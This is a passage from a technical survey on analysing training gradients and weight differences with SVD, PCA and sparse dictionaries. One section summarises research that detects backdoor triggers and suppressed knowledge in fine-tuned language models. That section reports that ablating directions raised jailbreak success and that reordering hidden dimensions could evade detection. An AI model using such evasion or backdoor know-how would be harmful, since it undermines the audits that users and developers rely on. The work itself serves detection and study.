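$$r_t = \sum_k a_{tk}\, v_k, \qquad a_{tk} = \sigma_k\, U_{tk}$$

Each $v_k$ is a direction in the weight space of the whole network, and moving along it changes many weights in fixed proportions. The amplitude $a_{tk}$ is how far step $t$ moved along $v_k$, so a component's amplitudes over all the steps show when training moved along its direction and by how much.

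Suppose a network has two weights and trains for four steps, with updates $(2, 0)$, $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The first component is $(1, 0)$, with amplitudes 2, 2, 0 and 0, and accounts for 80% of the total squared length. The second is $(0, 1)$, with amplitudes 0, 0, 1 and −1. The total difference is $(4, 0)$, which doesn't show the second component because its amplitudes cancel.

For the total difference, researchers usually decompose each weight matrix separately:

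$$\Delta W = \sum_i s_i\, p_i^{\top} q_i, \qquad x\,\Delta W = \sum_i s_i\,(x \cdot p_i)\, q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is a direction in the layer's input and $q_i$ a direction in its output. When the input points along $p_i$, the trained layer adds a multiple of $q_i$ to what the old layer would have produced. Each of these components has rank 1 and belongs to one matrix, whereas a component of the time series covers every layer, and its part in any single matrix can have any rank.

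### Two early forum experiments

Two forum posts, both closer to research notes than to finished studies, looked at gradients recorded throughout training. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, which found the "war" neuron described in the first section, searched for single weights with unusually large updates instead of using SVD. The researchers trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia text. They first recorded one update per batch of 20 texts, but saw no relationship between an update and the texts in its batch. Splitting each update by text worked better. For each weight, they collected the texts behind its largest changes and listed the words that were unusually common in them. One weight's list included "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer", each six to ten times as frequent as in the whole dataset.

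Weights with large updates often belonged to the same neuron, so the researchers grouped them by neuron and switched neurons off to see which predictions changed. Of 46 candidate neurons, 23 showed some link to specific words, and all 23 were in the last layer. Switching off one first-layer neuron changed the predictions of 330 words, only eight of which the method had picked out. The researchers could not connect the attention heads to the training text at all. They also noted that a feature spread thinly across a layer would change every weight slightly, and that a search for large updates cannot distinguish such changes from noise. SVD is better suited to such a feature because a component can combine small changes to many weights.

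*Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates* applied singular value decomposition to the gradients of a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The author saved the gradient at each of about 2,000 steps but analysed only 400 randomly chosen ones, because decomposing the full matrix crashed the computer. On average over ten repetitions, 92.5 singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest one.

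The author had expected about 2,000 singular values if nothing interesting was going on, and considered anything below 10% of that very interesting. The result was 92.5, or 4.6%, which is striking by this standard. But a table with 400 rows has at most 400 singular values, and 92.5 is 23% of those. The graph looked much the same with 300 steps as with 400, which suggests that the count was levelling off and partly answers this objection. The count also depends on the cut-off: the author estimated that a cut-off of 15% would have given about 40 singular values, and one of 5% about 200.

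The post suggests several meanings for the components, from stages in learning skills to "weird linear algebra stuff", but tests none of them. One planned test, for which the post reports no result, would use the amplitudes. If an agent in a maze first learns to go to a corner and later learns to go to a piece of cheese, the components for the first skill should have large amplitudes only early in training.

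### Objections to the MNIST experiment

One commenter asked whether the author had subtracted the mean, because otherwise the first component would probably be the mean itself. The author called this a good idea and promised to include it. Subtracting the mean from updates, however, would remove the net effect of training, because the mean update is the total change in the weights divided by the number of steps. In the four-step example the mean is $(1, 0)$, and after subtraction the first component has amplitudes 1, 1, −1 and −1, as if the first weight had gone up and come back down. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) subtracts the starting weights from each checkpoint instead of the mean, which preserves the net change.

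There is a good reason to decompose gradients or updates instead of weights. The weights at successive steps are almost identical, so a few components will account for most of their variation even if training only wanders at random. For a long random walk in many dimensions, component $k$ of the positions accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variation, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed the weights of three image classifiers during training, from a linear model to a ResNet-50. In every case the components resembled those of a random walk with drift. The individual steps of a random walk are unrelated, so their singular values are all about equal. A few dominant components of the updates are therefore better evidence of structure than a few dominant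 components of the weights.

This holds only if the updates are of similar size. A commenter gave the example of 1,000 mutually perpendicular updates, where the $n$th has length $1/n$. Only ten singular values reach a tenth of the largest, even though all 1,000 updates point in different directions. Since updates tend to shrink during training, the MNIST count may partly reflect how large the early updates were. Scaling every row to length one, as Michaud and colleagues did for their clusters, would remove this effect.

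The comments also contain the clearest attempt to interpret a component. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda trained networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule, a pattern called grokking. In 400 snapshots of one such network, only five singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest. The random-walk formula gives about ten, so a low count alone is not very informative. But subtracting the largest component from the model improved its answers on new examples, and the commenter was fairly sure that this component represented memorisation. The other four were hard to interpret, even though researchers already knew how this network computes its answers.

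### From components to changes in behaviour

Later work uses larger models and measures what the components do. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, decomposes a short rolling window of consecutive updates, so the directions can change during training. Xu treats the singular values above the largest relative drop as signal and the rest as noise. This rule gave two directions for a language model with 51 million weights and three for a GPT-2 with 124 million. But any list of unequal numbers has a largest drop, so the rule will also return a count for pure noise.

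Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, decomposes the differences between saved checkpoints and links each component to the model's output. If $f(x, \theta)$ is the output on input $x$, the output changes between two checkpoints by approximately

$$\sum_k a_{tk}\, \frac{\partial f(x, \theta_t)}{\partial \theta}\, v_k$$

Each term is one component's contribution. Honarvar applied this to 51 public checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which give 50 updates and 50 components. Honarvar ranked the components by their effect on 128 validation texts, then used the top 20 to reconstruct how training had changed the model's word scores on 128 other texts. The $R^2$ was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

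Even so, the reconstructed scores never ranked the trained model's top word first. The $R^2$ averages over 50,304 word scores, while a prediction depends only on the highest. With 101 checkpoints, 80 of the 100 components, and more precise integration between checkpoints, the top word matched for 64.1% of texts. With the undivided updates, it matched for 96.9%, so most of the remaining gap came from the missing components.

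The directions in which the weights moved most differed from those that most affected the output. The five components with the largest effect on the output gave an $R^2$ of 0.728, compared with 0.134 for the five with the largest movement. Ranking components by singular value, as is usual, would have missed much of what the model learned.

Honarvar also tested whether learning depends on the leading components, using one-layer transformers that had to find an earlier copy of a token and predict what followed it. After a normal run, Honarvar restarted training from the same initial weights and removed chosen components from every gradient. After 7,000 steps, accuracy on new examples was 95.7% with no components removed and 29.8% with the top component removed. Removing components with similar movement but less effect on the output left accuracy between 86% and 89%. This is good causal evidence,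 but it covers only one tiny task, and the components came from a run that had already succeeded. Honarvar did not link components to particular circuits or test whether they recur across runs.

### Reading a fine-tuned model's weight difference

Studying the total weight difference has produced more results on full-sized language models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a base model's weights from its fine-tuned version's and treat the leading singular vectors of the difference as directions that represent what the model learned in fine-tuning. They first applied this method to backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that make a model abandon its safety rules.

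They give a simple case in which a component must match the training data. Suppose a layer always receives the same input $x$ during training, and the backward vector at step $t$ is $\delta_t$. Then

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t x^{\top} \delta_t = -\eta\, x^{\top} \Big(\sum_t \delta_t\Big)$$

If the input $x$ is the same at every step, the total change has rank 1 however long training lasts, and its input direction is exactly $x$. A trigger phrase that recurs in many training examples comes close to this case. Real inputs vary, though, and they drift as the layers below change.

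The method works as follows:

1. For every layer, compute the weight difference of the two matrices that write into the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP.
2. Keep the 20 output directions $q_i$ with the largest singular values from each, 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
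4. Flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges.

Along a given direction, a new ordinary input has a $1/n$ chance of being the highest of $n$ and the same chance of being the lowest. The expected false alarm rate for $t$ directions is therefore at most about $2t/n$, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower, probably because false alarms occur on the same inputs for many directions.

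The table shows how many of the targeted inputs the method flagged by the end of the model's reply. Besides backdoored models, Zhong and Raghunathan tested "unlearned" models, which developers had fine-tuned to suppress certain knowledge or outputs.

| What fine-tuning added | Flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, by LoRA (5 models) | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor, by full fine-tuning (45 checkpoints, averages for 3 trigger types) | 93–100% | 0.6% |
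| Backdoor, by reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback (5 models) | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Suppression of harmful output | 95.4% | 0.9% |

The weakest backdoor result came from a LoRA model with several triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. But a new model with rarer triggers raised the share detected only from 67% to 70%, although it doubled the share detected before the reply began. Results for full fine-tuning also depended on how the models were trained. An earlier set of models, trained on other data and prone to incoherent answers, had detection rates between 56% and 99%.

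Removing the flagged directions from the activations changed the models' behaviour, which shows that the directions help cause it. In the model trained to unlearn hazardous biology, removing them recovered 77% of the original model's score on a test of that knowledge. In the model trained to suppress harmful output, removing them and adding a short piece of text to the prompt raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82.1%. Fine-tuning had apparently hidden these abilities without erasing them.

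### What the directions say about ordinary models

A harder test is to find out what fine-tuning taught a model without being told what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 wrote a short label based on the ten conversations most similar to it and the ten least similar. Labels for 26 of Qwen's directions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. Qwen did use emoji most, in 50% of its answers to prompts that suited them. The labels did not predict the large difference between OLMo, which used them in 26%, and Llama, which used them in 6%.

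OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could compare it with the labels. Mathematics made up between 4.8% and 7.7% of the examples they sampled, but only 1.5% of the labels mentioned it. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7%, and no label mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic may not be enough to change a model's behaviour, and note that OLMo remained poor at school mathematics. The labels may also reflect the million conversations as much as the weights. Depending on the model, between 47% and 67% of the labels contained the word "multilingual", perhaps only because text in many languages tends to produce extreme activations.

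The method requires the base model's weights, and an audit can't be used to describe a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan also warn that a developer could evade the method by reordering the fine-tuned model's hidden dimensions, although the unusually large weight difference would reveal this.

In image models, the directions are easier to interpret. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same vector space, so that words can describe its internal directions. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies on photographs of flowers, pets or birds, decomposed the weight differences of the attention heads, and expressed each output direction as a combination of a few concepts from a dictionary. A language model classified most directions as matching the subject of the training data, with both full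 fine-tuning and LoRA. Examples include "alpine flowers" in the flower model and "english bulldog" in the pet model. Such matches are more likely here than after broad instruction tuning, because each model was trained on only one subject.

Some weight differences are spread over many directions. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, decomposes the difference between two sets of weights for a code-writing model with 32 billion weights. On average, the ten largest singular values of a matrix explained only 10% to 19% of the change. Even a fifth of the components explained less than 80%, and the change was spread almost evenly over 62 of the 64 layers. A few leading directions could still reveal a prominent behaviour in such a model, but they would leave most of the change unexplained.

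### Components across many fine-tuned models

With many fine-tuned versions of one base model, each row of the table can represent a whole training run. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) did this before most of the work above. The researchers fine-tuned an image generator about 65,000 times, each time training a rank-1 LoRA adapter of about 100,000 weights on pictures of one synthetic person. They then ran principal component analysis on the adapters and kept 1,000 components.

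These components span a space of models that can draw particular people. When the researchers restricted fine-tuning to this space and used one photograph of a person, the resulting model's pictures scored 0.64 for similarity to that person's face. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning scored 0.43 with one photograph and 0.69 with several. The researchers repeated the analysis with 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car.

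The directions that people could name came from linear classifiers trained on the adapters with labels such as "male" or "beard". Each classifier supplied a direction for editing its attribute. Principal components served only to reduce the data's dimensionality. Attributes that tend to occur together, such as gender and facial hair, had overlapping directions, though the overlap shrank as the number of models grew.

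### What the total difference loses

The total difference does not record the order of learning. In the four-step example, rearranging the updates leaves the total at $(4, 0)$. The directions and singular values for the time series also stay the same, and only the order of the amplitudes changes. Finding which skill came first therefore requires the amplitudes.

Comparing the first and last weights also misses changes that training later reversed, like the second component in the example. Nanda's network memorised for its first 1,400 steps, developed a general method until about step 10,300, then gradually removed what it had memorised. The comparison would show little of that early memorisation.

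The total also doesn't show how a change affected the model at the time. When Honarvar kept the Pythia components and amplitudes but calculated all their effects at the starting weights, the $R^2$ fell from 0.967 for the top 20 components to −0.018 for all of them, slightly worse than a constant guess. The same direction had different effects at different points in training. This matters less for understanding only what the finished model does, because its weights are available for testing.

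The total weight change can also include changes that don't affect the model's output. For example, if training doubles the weights of one linear layer and halves those of the next, both matrices change a lot but the output stays the same. A leading singular vector of the difference may therefore describe a change with no effect on behaviour.

Saving checkpoints recovers part of the history. But comparing two checkpoints shows only the net change between them, so it misses any change that training made and then reversed. In the Pythia data, 50 gaps between checkpoints cover 143,000 steps, an average of 2,860 each. Recording every update for every text would avoid these omissions, but *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* estimates that it would take 490 exabytes for a model the size of GPT-3, before any compression.

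## Choosing between projection, principal components and sparse dictionaries

A researcher with a table of gradients can project them onto known directions, run PCA or learn a sparse dictionary. The choice depends on what the researcher already knows and on how each method can mislead.

### When the directions are already known

Projection, as in the Backward Lens and persona vectors, takes only one dot product per gradient and named direction, but the two must be in the same space. A persona vector is in activation space, so it can be compared with a backward vector but not directly with the gradient of a weight matrix.

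Projection can mislead when the named directions overlap. In the L3D example of two overlapping subnetworks, a gradient along one also had a positive dot product with the other. Solving for the combination of directions that equals the gradient avoids this error, but it works only when there are no more directions than dimensions. A model's vocabulary usually has many more embeddings than dimensions, so many combinations of words would fit the same gradient equally well.

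The researcher can also calculate how much of a gradient the supplied directions capture. For example, the direction $(1, 0)$ captures 36% of the squared length of the gradient $(0.6, 0.8)$. The other 64% may contain a skill missing from the list, or only noise, and the researcher can't determine which from the projection.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Position* that SAEs trained on activations are more useful for discovering concepts the researcher can't name beforehand than for acting on ones the researcher can. Two large evaluations support the claim that SAEs are less useful for known concepts. In one, classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, did no better with SAE coefficients than with the original activations. In the other, the AxBench benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning steered a model better than SAE features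 did. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction holds less information than the original vector. The same is true of a reconstructed gradient, so there is little reason to use a dictionary to measure a direction that already has a name.

The AxBench result depended partly on the labels. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) labelled SAE features by matching them to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Its SAE features came close to LoRA on AxBench but still did worse than prompting. A learned direction can therefore seem useless because someone mislabelled it, and the same risk applies to atoms that people name by reading a few documents.

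### Three skills in a plane

Suppose gradients have two entries and a dataset teaches three equally common skills. Arithmetic documents have a gradient at 0 degrees, French documents at 60 degrees and code documents at 120 degrees, all of length one:

$$(1, 0), \qquad (0.5, 0.87), \qquad (-0.5, 0.87)$$

PCA finds the direction with the largest total squared projection. Along the horizontal axis, the squared projections are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.5. Along the vertical axis, they are 0, 0.75 and 0.75, which also add up to 1.5. The total is 1.5 in every other direction too, so every pair of perpendicular axes is an equally good solution for PCA.

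In practice, PCA still returns two components, but their directions depend on small differences in the sample. With 34 arithmetic, 33 French and 33 code documents, the first component points along arithmetic. Replacing one arithmetic document with a French one makes it point along French, a turn of 60 degrees. When two components have nearly equal singular values, only the plane they span is reliable.

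Subtracting the average gradient first gives PCA a preferred axis, but that axis matches none of the skills. The first component is $(0.87, -0.5)$ and accounts for 90% of the variation. Arithmetic scores 0.87 on it, French 0 and code −0.87. Someone who read the highest- and lowest-scoring documents would see a contrast between arithmetic and code and miss French.

A sparse dictionary with three atoms can recover all three skills. With atoms along the skills, each document needs one coefficient of 1. With perpendicular atoms at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, French and code documents each need coefficients that add up to 1.37. Building a unit vector from unit-length atoms takes coefficients whose absolute values add up to at least 1, because no path between two points is shorter than the straight line. The total is 1 only when an atom lies along the vector. Among three-atom dictionaries that reproduce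 the gradients, the one whose atoms match the skills, up to sign, therefore has the lowest sparsity penalty.

Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, generated points in a plane by mixing three directions in random strengths, then trained a dictionary that started from random directions. The learned directions matched the true ones, and they matched again when the points were mixed from four directions. PCA can't recover three or four directions in a plane because it returns no more directions than there are dimensions (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999). It also assumes that the data form a Gaussian cloud. PCA uses only the squared projections of the data, and these are the same for the three skills as for a round Gaussian cloud, so it can't distinguish the two.

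### What a sparse dictionary can get wrong

Now add a document that teaches arithmetic and code in equal parts. Its gradient is

$$(1, 0) + (-0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87)$$

Suppose two features other than French contribute to a document's gradient, and their sum exactly equals the French gradient. A sparse dictionary will assign the document to French, because the penalty is smaller for one atom than for two. Exact coincidences like this are unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the penalty still favours explanations that use fewer atoms, whether or not they are true. Lewicki and Sejnowski also warn that squeezing many sources into fewer dimensions loses information, which limits how well any method can separate them.

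With a dictionary, the researcher also has to choose the number of atoms and the penalty, and with only two atoms the example above has no correct solution. According to *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011), PCA can be defined as finding either the directions of greatest variation or the best reconstruction, with the same result. Once the components or coefficients must be sparse, the two definitions give different answers, and the reconstruction version becomes non-convex. Training can therefore settle on different atoms from different starting points, whereas PCA's answer is fixed unless singular values tie.

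The extra effort of learning a sparse dictionary has brought benefits on data other than gradients. On small patches of natural photographs, *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) found that dictionary learning produced localised features, while PCA's spread over the whole patch. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) edited a language model's activations to move its output towards a target. Sparse dictionaries achieved the same change as PCA with fewer and smaller edits, but a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not. A stronger penalty made the reconstruction worse and limited how close the output could get to the target.

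### Splitting the same gradients both ways

*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) applied both PCA and an SAE to the gradients of an image generator's loss with respect to a text embedding, keeping the generator's weights fixed.

The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by a prompt. Different starting noise gives different images for the same prompt. ELROND uses these differences to find out how the model can vary a concept such as "cat":

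1. Generate about 5,000 images of the concept from different starting noise.
2. Pick two images, $x_i$ and $x_j$. Add noise to $x_i$ and have the model estimate the clean image in a single step, which gives $\hat x_i$.
3. Compute the gradient of the squared difference between this estimate and $x_j$ with respect to $e$, the embedding of the concept's token:

$$g_{ij} = \nabla_e\, \lVert \hat x_i(e) - x_j \rVert^2$$

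4. Repeat this for about 30,000 gradients and decompose them with PCA or an SAE.
5. Add one or more of the resulting directions to the token's embedding and generate new images.

Moving the embedding against the gradient $g_{ij}$ makes the estimate more like $x_j$. If $x_i$ shows a black cat and $x_j$ a white one, the gradient should contain information about colour. L3D similarly compares the outputs for two inputs, but takes the gradient with respect to a model's weights.

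### A test with known dimensions

To test the method on a problem with a known answer, Skierś and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on 100,000 pictures of squares, triangles and circles. Nine numbers described each picture, and a linear map turned them into a 64-dimensional embedding. Squares varied only in their three colour values, triangles in colour and size, and circles in colour, size and position. The gradients should therefore span 3, 4 and 6 dimensions, respectively. An autoencoder estimated the number of dimensions from the gradients, and PCA then kept that many components.

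The autoencoder estimated the number of dimensions correctly for squares and triangles, but for circles it found 8 instead of 6. PCA's components covered more than 90% of the true subspace for every shape. For circles they covered 96.8% of it, but only 72.6% of the subspace they spanned was correct. The two extra dimensions account for the difference between these figures, since $0.968 \times 6/8 = 0.726$.

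Moving the embedding along the extra directions changed the pictures six to nine times as much as moving it along random ones. Skierś and colleagues conclude that the model does respond to these directions. Its training data never constrained its response to them, so the gradients are accurate and the flaw is in the model.

This test used PCA but not the SAE, and it measured only whether the components span the right subspace. In the three-skill plane, any two perpendicular axes would score perfectly on both measures, even if neither matched a skill. The result therefore shows that gradients can reveal how many ways a model can vary an image, but not that one component controls size and another colour.

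### Discovered and random directions

The correct directions aren't known for full-sized models, so Skierś and colleagues compared ELROND's directions with random ones of the same length. They used SDXL-DMD, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL trained to work in four steps. For each of five concepts, they generated 2,000 pairs of images. In each pair, one image had a direction added to the embedding and the other didn't, and they used DreamSim to score how different the two looked. The average score for cats was 0.230 with ELROND's directions and 0.068 with random ones, and the ratio was also about three for the other four concepts.

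A random direction is a weak baseline, however. The embedding has 2,048 dimensions and PCA kept 77 components for cats, so on average only $77/2048$, or about 4%, of a random direction's squared length lies in the subspace those components span. Almost any direction in that subspace might do better, so the comparison shows that the gradients locate the part of the space to which the model is sensitive, but not that each direction has a meaning.

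### SliderSpace and the use of an outside model

*SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies PCA to the same kind of problem, but uses image embeddings rather than gradients. It generates about 5,000 images from a prompt, converts them to vectors with CLIP, and computes the principal components of these vectors. For each component, it trains a small LoRA adapter, called a "slider", that changes the generator's images along that component in CLIP's space.

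SliderSpace can find only variations that CLIP represents, and Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may miss some culturally specific or subtle artistic concepts. The choice of outside model also changes the results. When they replaced CLIP with FaceNet, a face-recognition model, the sliders for "person" controlled attributes such as appearance and age. PCA finds the directions, but the researcher's choice of model limits which ones it can find, just as a fixed list limits a projection.

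Skierś and colleagues argue that CLIP organises images differently from the generator. They created 700 sequences of images by moving the prompt's embedding in equal steps from one concept to another. In CLIP's space, the direct distance between the two ends was on average 17% of the length of the path. They take this as evidence that the path is strongly curved, but jitter could also explain it. Consecutive steps had an average cosine similarity of −0.47, close to the −0.5 expected from points scattered at random around a single position.

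ELROND's directions produced more varied images than SliderSpace's in the main experiments. ELROND's gradients take a lot of compute, so Skierś and colleagues also compared the methods with about 75 minutes each on four graphics cards, which limited ELROND to about 2,500 gradients. ELROND's images were still more varied for four of the five concepts, though only barely for dogs, but SliderSpace's matched the prompt slightly better for those four. SliderSpace's images were more varied for cars. SliderSpace has to train a new adapter for every direction, whereas ELROND obtains all its directions from one set of gradients.

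### Principal components against the SAE

ELROND's two versions differed most clearly in a test of image variety. Fast models such as SDXL-DMD tend to produce similar images for the same prompt, a problem known as mode collapse. Skierś and colleagues generated images with SDXL-DMD, adding three randomly chosen directions each time, and compared them with 10,000 images from the original SDXL. The table shows the FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images, so lower is better.

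| Concept | No added directions | SliderSpace | ELROND with PCA | ELROND with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 37.55 | 31.80 | 26.57 | 26.35 |
| Cat | 38.79 | 21.69 | 23.60 | 19.94 |
| Dog | 50.25 | 38.25 | 32.95 | 25.13 |
| Monster | 103.95 | 136.89 | 107.46 | 99.63 |
| Person | 86.94 | 41.52 | 47.35 | 38.90 |

The SAE had a lower FID than PCA on all five concepts, by a wide margin for dogs and a tiny one for cars. PCA did worse than SliderSpace on cats and people, and on monsters it did worse than adding no directions.

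The SAE's lead may come partly from how Skierś and colleagues chose directions. They drew them at random, so a minor principal component was as likely to be picked as the largest one. The SAE has more directions where gradients are common, so a random draw from it follows the data more closely. Skierś and colleagues also explain its lead this way. Drawing principal components in proportion to their size would show how much of the lead remains.

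On other measurements, PCA's images covered more of SDXL's range on four of the five concepts, while the SAE's were at least as faithful to SDXL on all five. For dogs, PCA's images covered 72% of the range and the SAE's covered 61%, but 11% of the SAE's images fell within the range, compared with 8% of PCA's. Even without added directions, only 14% of SDXL-DMD's images did.

To check that the added variety concerned the concept itself, Skierś and colleagues had a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, rate 300 image pairs per method from 1 to 5. Both versions changed the target attribute about equally, scoring 4.79 for the SAE and 4.76 for PCA. The SAE had smaller side effects, with changes in composition scoring 1.62 against 1.89 for PCA, and similar gaps for background and style. The SAE's directions thus seem slightly cleaner rather than stronger. In a separate user study, 40 people preferred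 ELROND, but they saw only its PCA version, so the result doesn't help to choose between PCA and the SAE.

The SAE found between 1,425 and 1,880 directions per concept, compared with 65 to 95 for PCA. That doesn't mean the generator has over a thousand separate ways to vary a car, because the number of directions an SAE uses can grow with the size of its dictionary. On the monster data, an SAE with 2,048 directions used 1,497 of them, and one with 65,536 used 9,228. Matena and Raffel's components similarly kept splitting when they allowed more components.

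Skierś and colleagues also ran PCA on each of two sets of images generated from different starting noise, and the two subspaces overlapped by 93%. They did not run this test on the SAE. Some directions from both methods changed nothing visible or produced only garbled textures, so a person has to inspect each one before using it.

### What this does not show about language models

ELROND's gradients describe changes to a prompt's embedding, so the FID results are not evidence that an SAE recovers learned skills from weight gradients.

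Skierś and colleagues also had about 15 gradients per dimension of the embedding, while Rosser's Gradient Atoms had less than one per dimension of the compressed gradients, which makes its dictionary more likely to fit noise. Each ELROND run used gradients from a single concept, whereas a set of training documents mixes many tasks. Weight gradients cover many layers with very different curvature, so the choice of rescaling could change which method does better.

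No direct comparison of PCA and an SAE on a language model's weight gradients seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the preference for sparse dictionaries there is based mainly on the geometry and on results from other kinds of data. The closest evidence from a language model's weights comes from Matena and Raffel, who found that SVD components affected their own examples much less selectively than components that could overlap. Their method factored Fisher matrices and did not use an SAE.

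### Matching the method to the question

The methods can also be combined. PCA can reduce the dimension of the gradients before dictionary learning, although this discards any skill that lies mainly outside the components kept. Once someone has named and checked an atom, projection can measure it in new gradients without relearning the dictionary.

| Question | Method | What it needs | How it can mislead |
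|---|---|---|---|
| Would training on this text strengthen a trait that already has a name? | Projection onto a trait direction | A direction extracted from the same model | It misses other traits and gives credit to overlapping ones |
| Which words does an edit make more likely? | Projection onto embeddings | One backward pass | Words for early layers may be meaningless |
| How many dimensions do the gradients or updates occupy? | PCA | Enough examples to separate structure from noise | The axes may match no single skill |
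| When did training move the weights in a given direction? | PCA on recorded updates | Updates or frequent checkpoints | Large early updates can dominate |
| Which skills does a dataset teach, when documents combine several? | Sparse dictionary of training gradients | Thousands of gradients, a dictionary size and a penalty | It can split one skill or merge a common combination into one atom |
| Which weights does a trained model use for different inputs? | Sparse dictionary of output-difference gradients, as in L3D | Many input pairs and a limit on active subnetworks | Low error does not guarantee the right subnetworks |

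## Testing whether a component is real

Every method in the earlier sections returns components regardless of what the data contain. PCA finds principal components even in pure noise, and a sparse dictionary set to 500 atoms returns 500. Before trusting a component, a researcher needs to run checks that it could fail. It makes sense to start with checks that need only the stored gradients and leave new training runs until last, because a component that fails an early check doesn't need the later ones.

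### Reconstruction on held-out gradients

To test a dictionary on new data, a researcher can learn it from, say, 4,000 documents, freeze the atoms, and find coefficients for another 1,000 documents with the same sparsity penalty. The dictionary fails the test if its reconstruction error is much higher on the new documents. This can happen because a dictionary can fit noise in the documents it was learned from. For example, with 4,000 random vectors in 6,800 dimensions, the size of Rosser's compressed gradients, the best 500 directions capture about 30% of the squared length. The same directions capture only 500/6,800, or about 7%, of the squared length of new random vectors.

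Low held-out error doesn't show that the atoms are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data whose true features were known. Each 100-dimensional vector mixed about 20 of 3,200 features, and each SAE had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of those three found only 3. The fourth, a TopK autoencoder, recovered 99.9%.

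The next experiment made some features far more common than others, as in real text. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The skills in a training set probably vary in frequency too, so a gradient dictionary could capture the common ones and reproduce the rest by combining components.

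Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show how this can happen in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They prove that when a dictionary has more directions than there are true features, some solutions reach zero error without matching any true feature. Training can also stop at a poor solution. In one of their examples, there are two features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the dictionary has two directions. One direction responds to both features and reconstructs each as $(0.5, 0.5)$, while the other is never active. The error is well above zero, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it. The argument doesn't assume that the vectors are activations, so it also applies to gradients.

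### Stability across random seeds

If training can stop at different solutions, the next check is to relearn the dictionary from a different random start and see which atoms reappear. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for activations in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, and paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximise their average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the same partner.

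Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds, shared only 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some unmatched features still looked meaningful. In one pair of SAEs, a feature found in only one of them responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well.

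In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. The average was about 75%, with most features returning in nearly every run or almost none. This may be higher than the earlier figure because the dictionary was smaller and only decoder directions were matched. Unstable features mattered less than stable ones. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

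Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs spanned much the same subspace. Similarly, in the example of three skills in a plane, PCA's axes could turn by 60 degrees without changing the plane. When an atom fails to reappear in another run, it is therefore worth testing whether the group of atoms around it spans the same space in each run. If it does, the researcher can make claims about the subspace but not about the single direction.

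It is hard to guess how much dictionaries of gradients would overlap between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries and in SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, and Rosser's dictionary has 500 atoms and was trained with such a penalty. But Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap grew with the length of training. They trained on 8 billion tokens, while Rosser had 5,000 gradients. Rosser's main text does not compare seeds.

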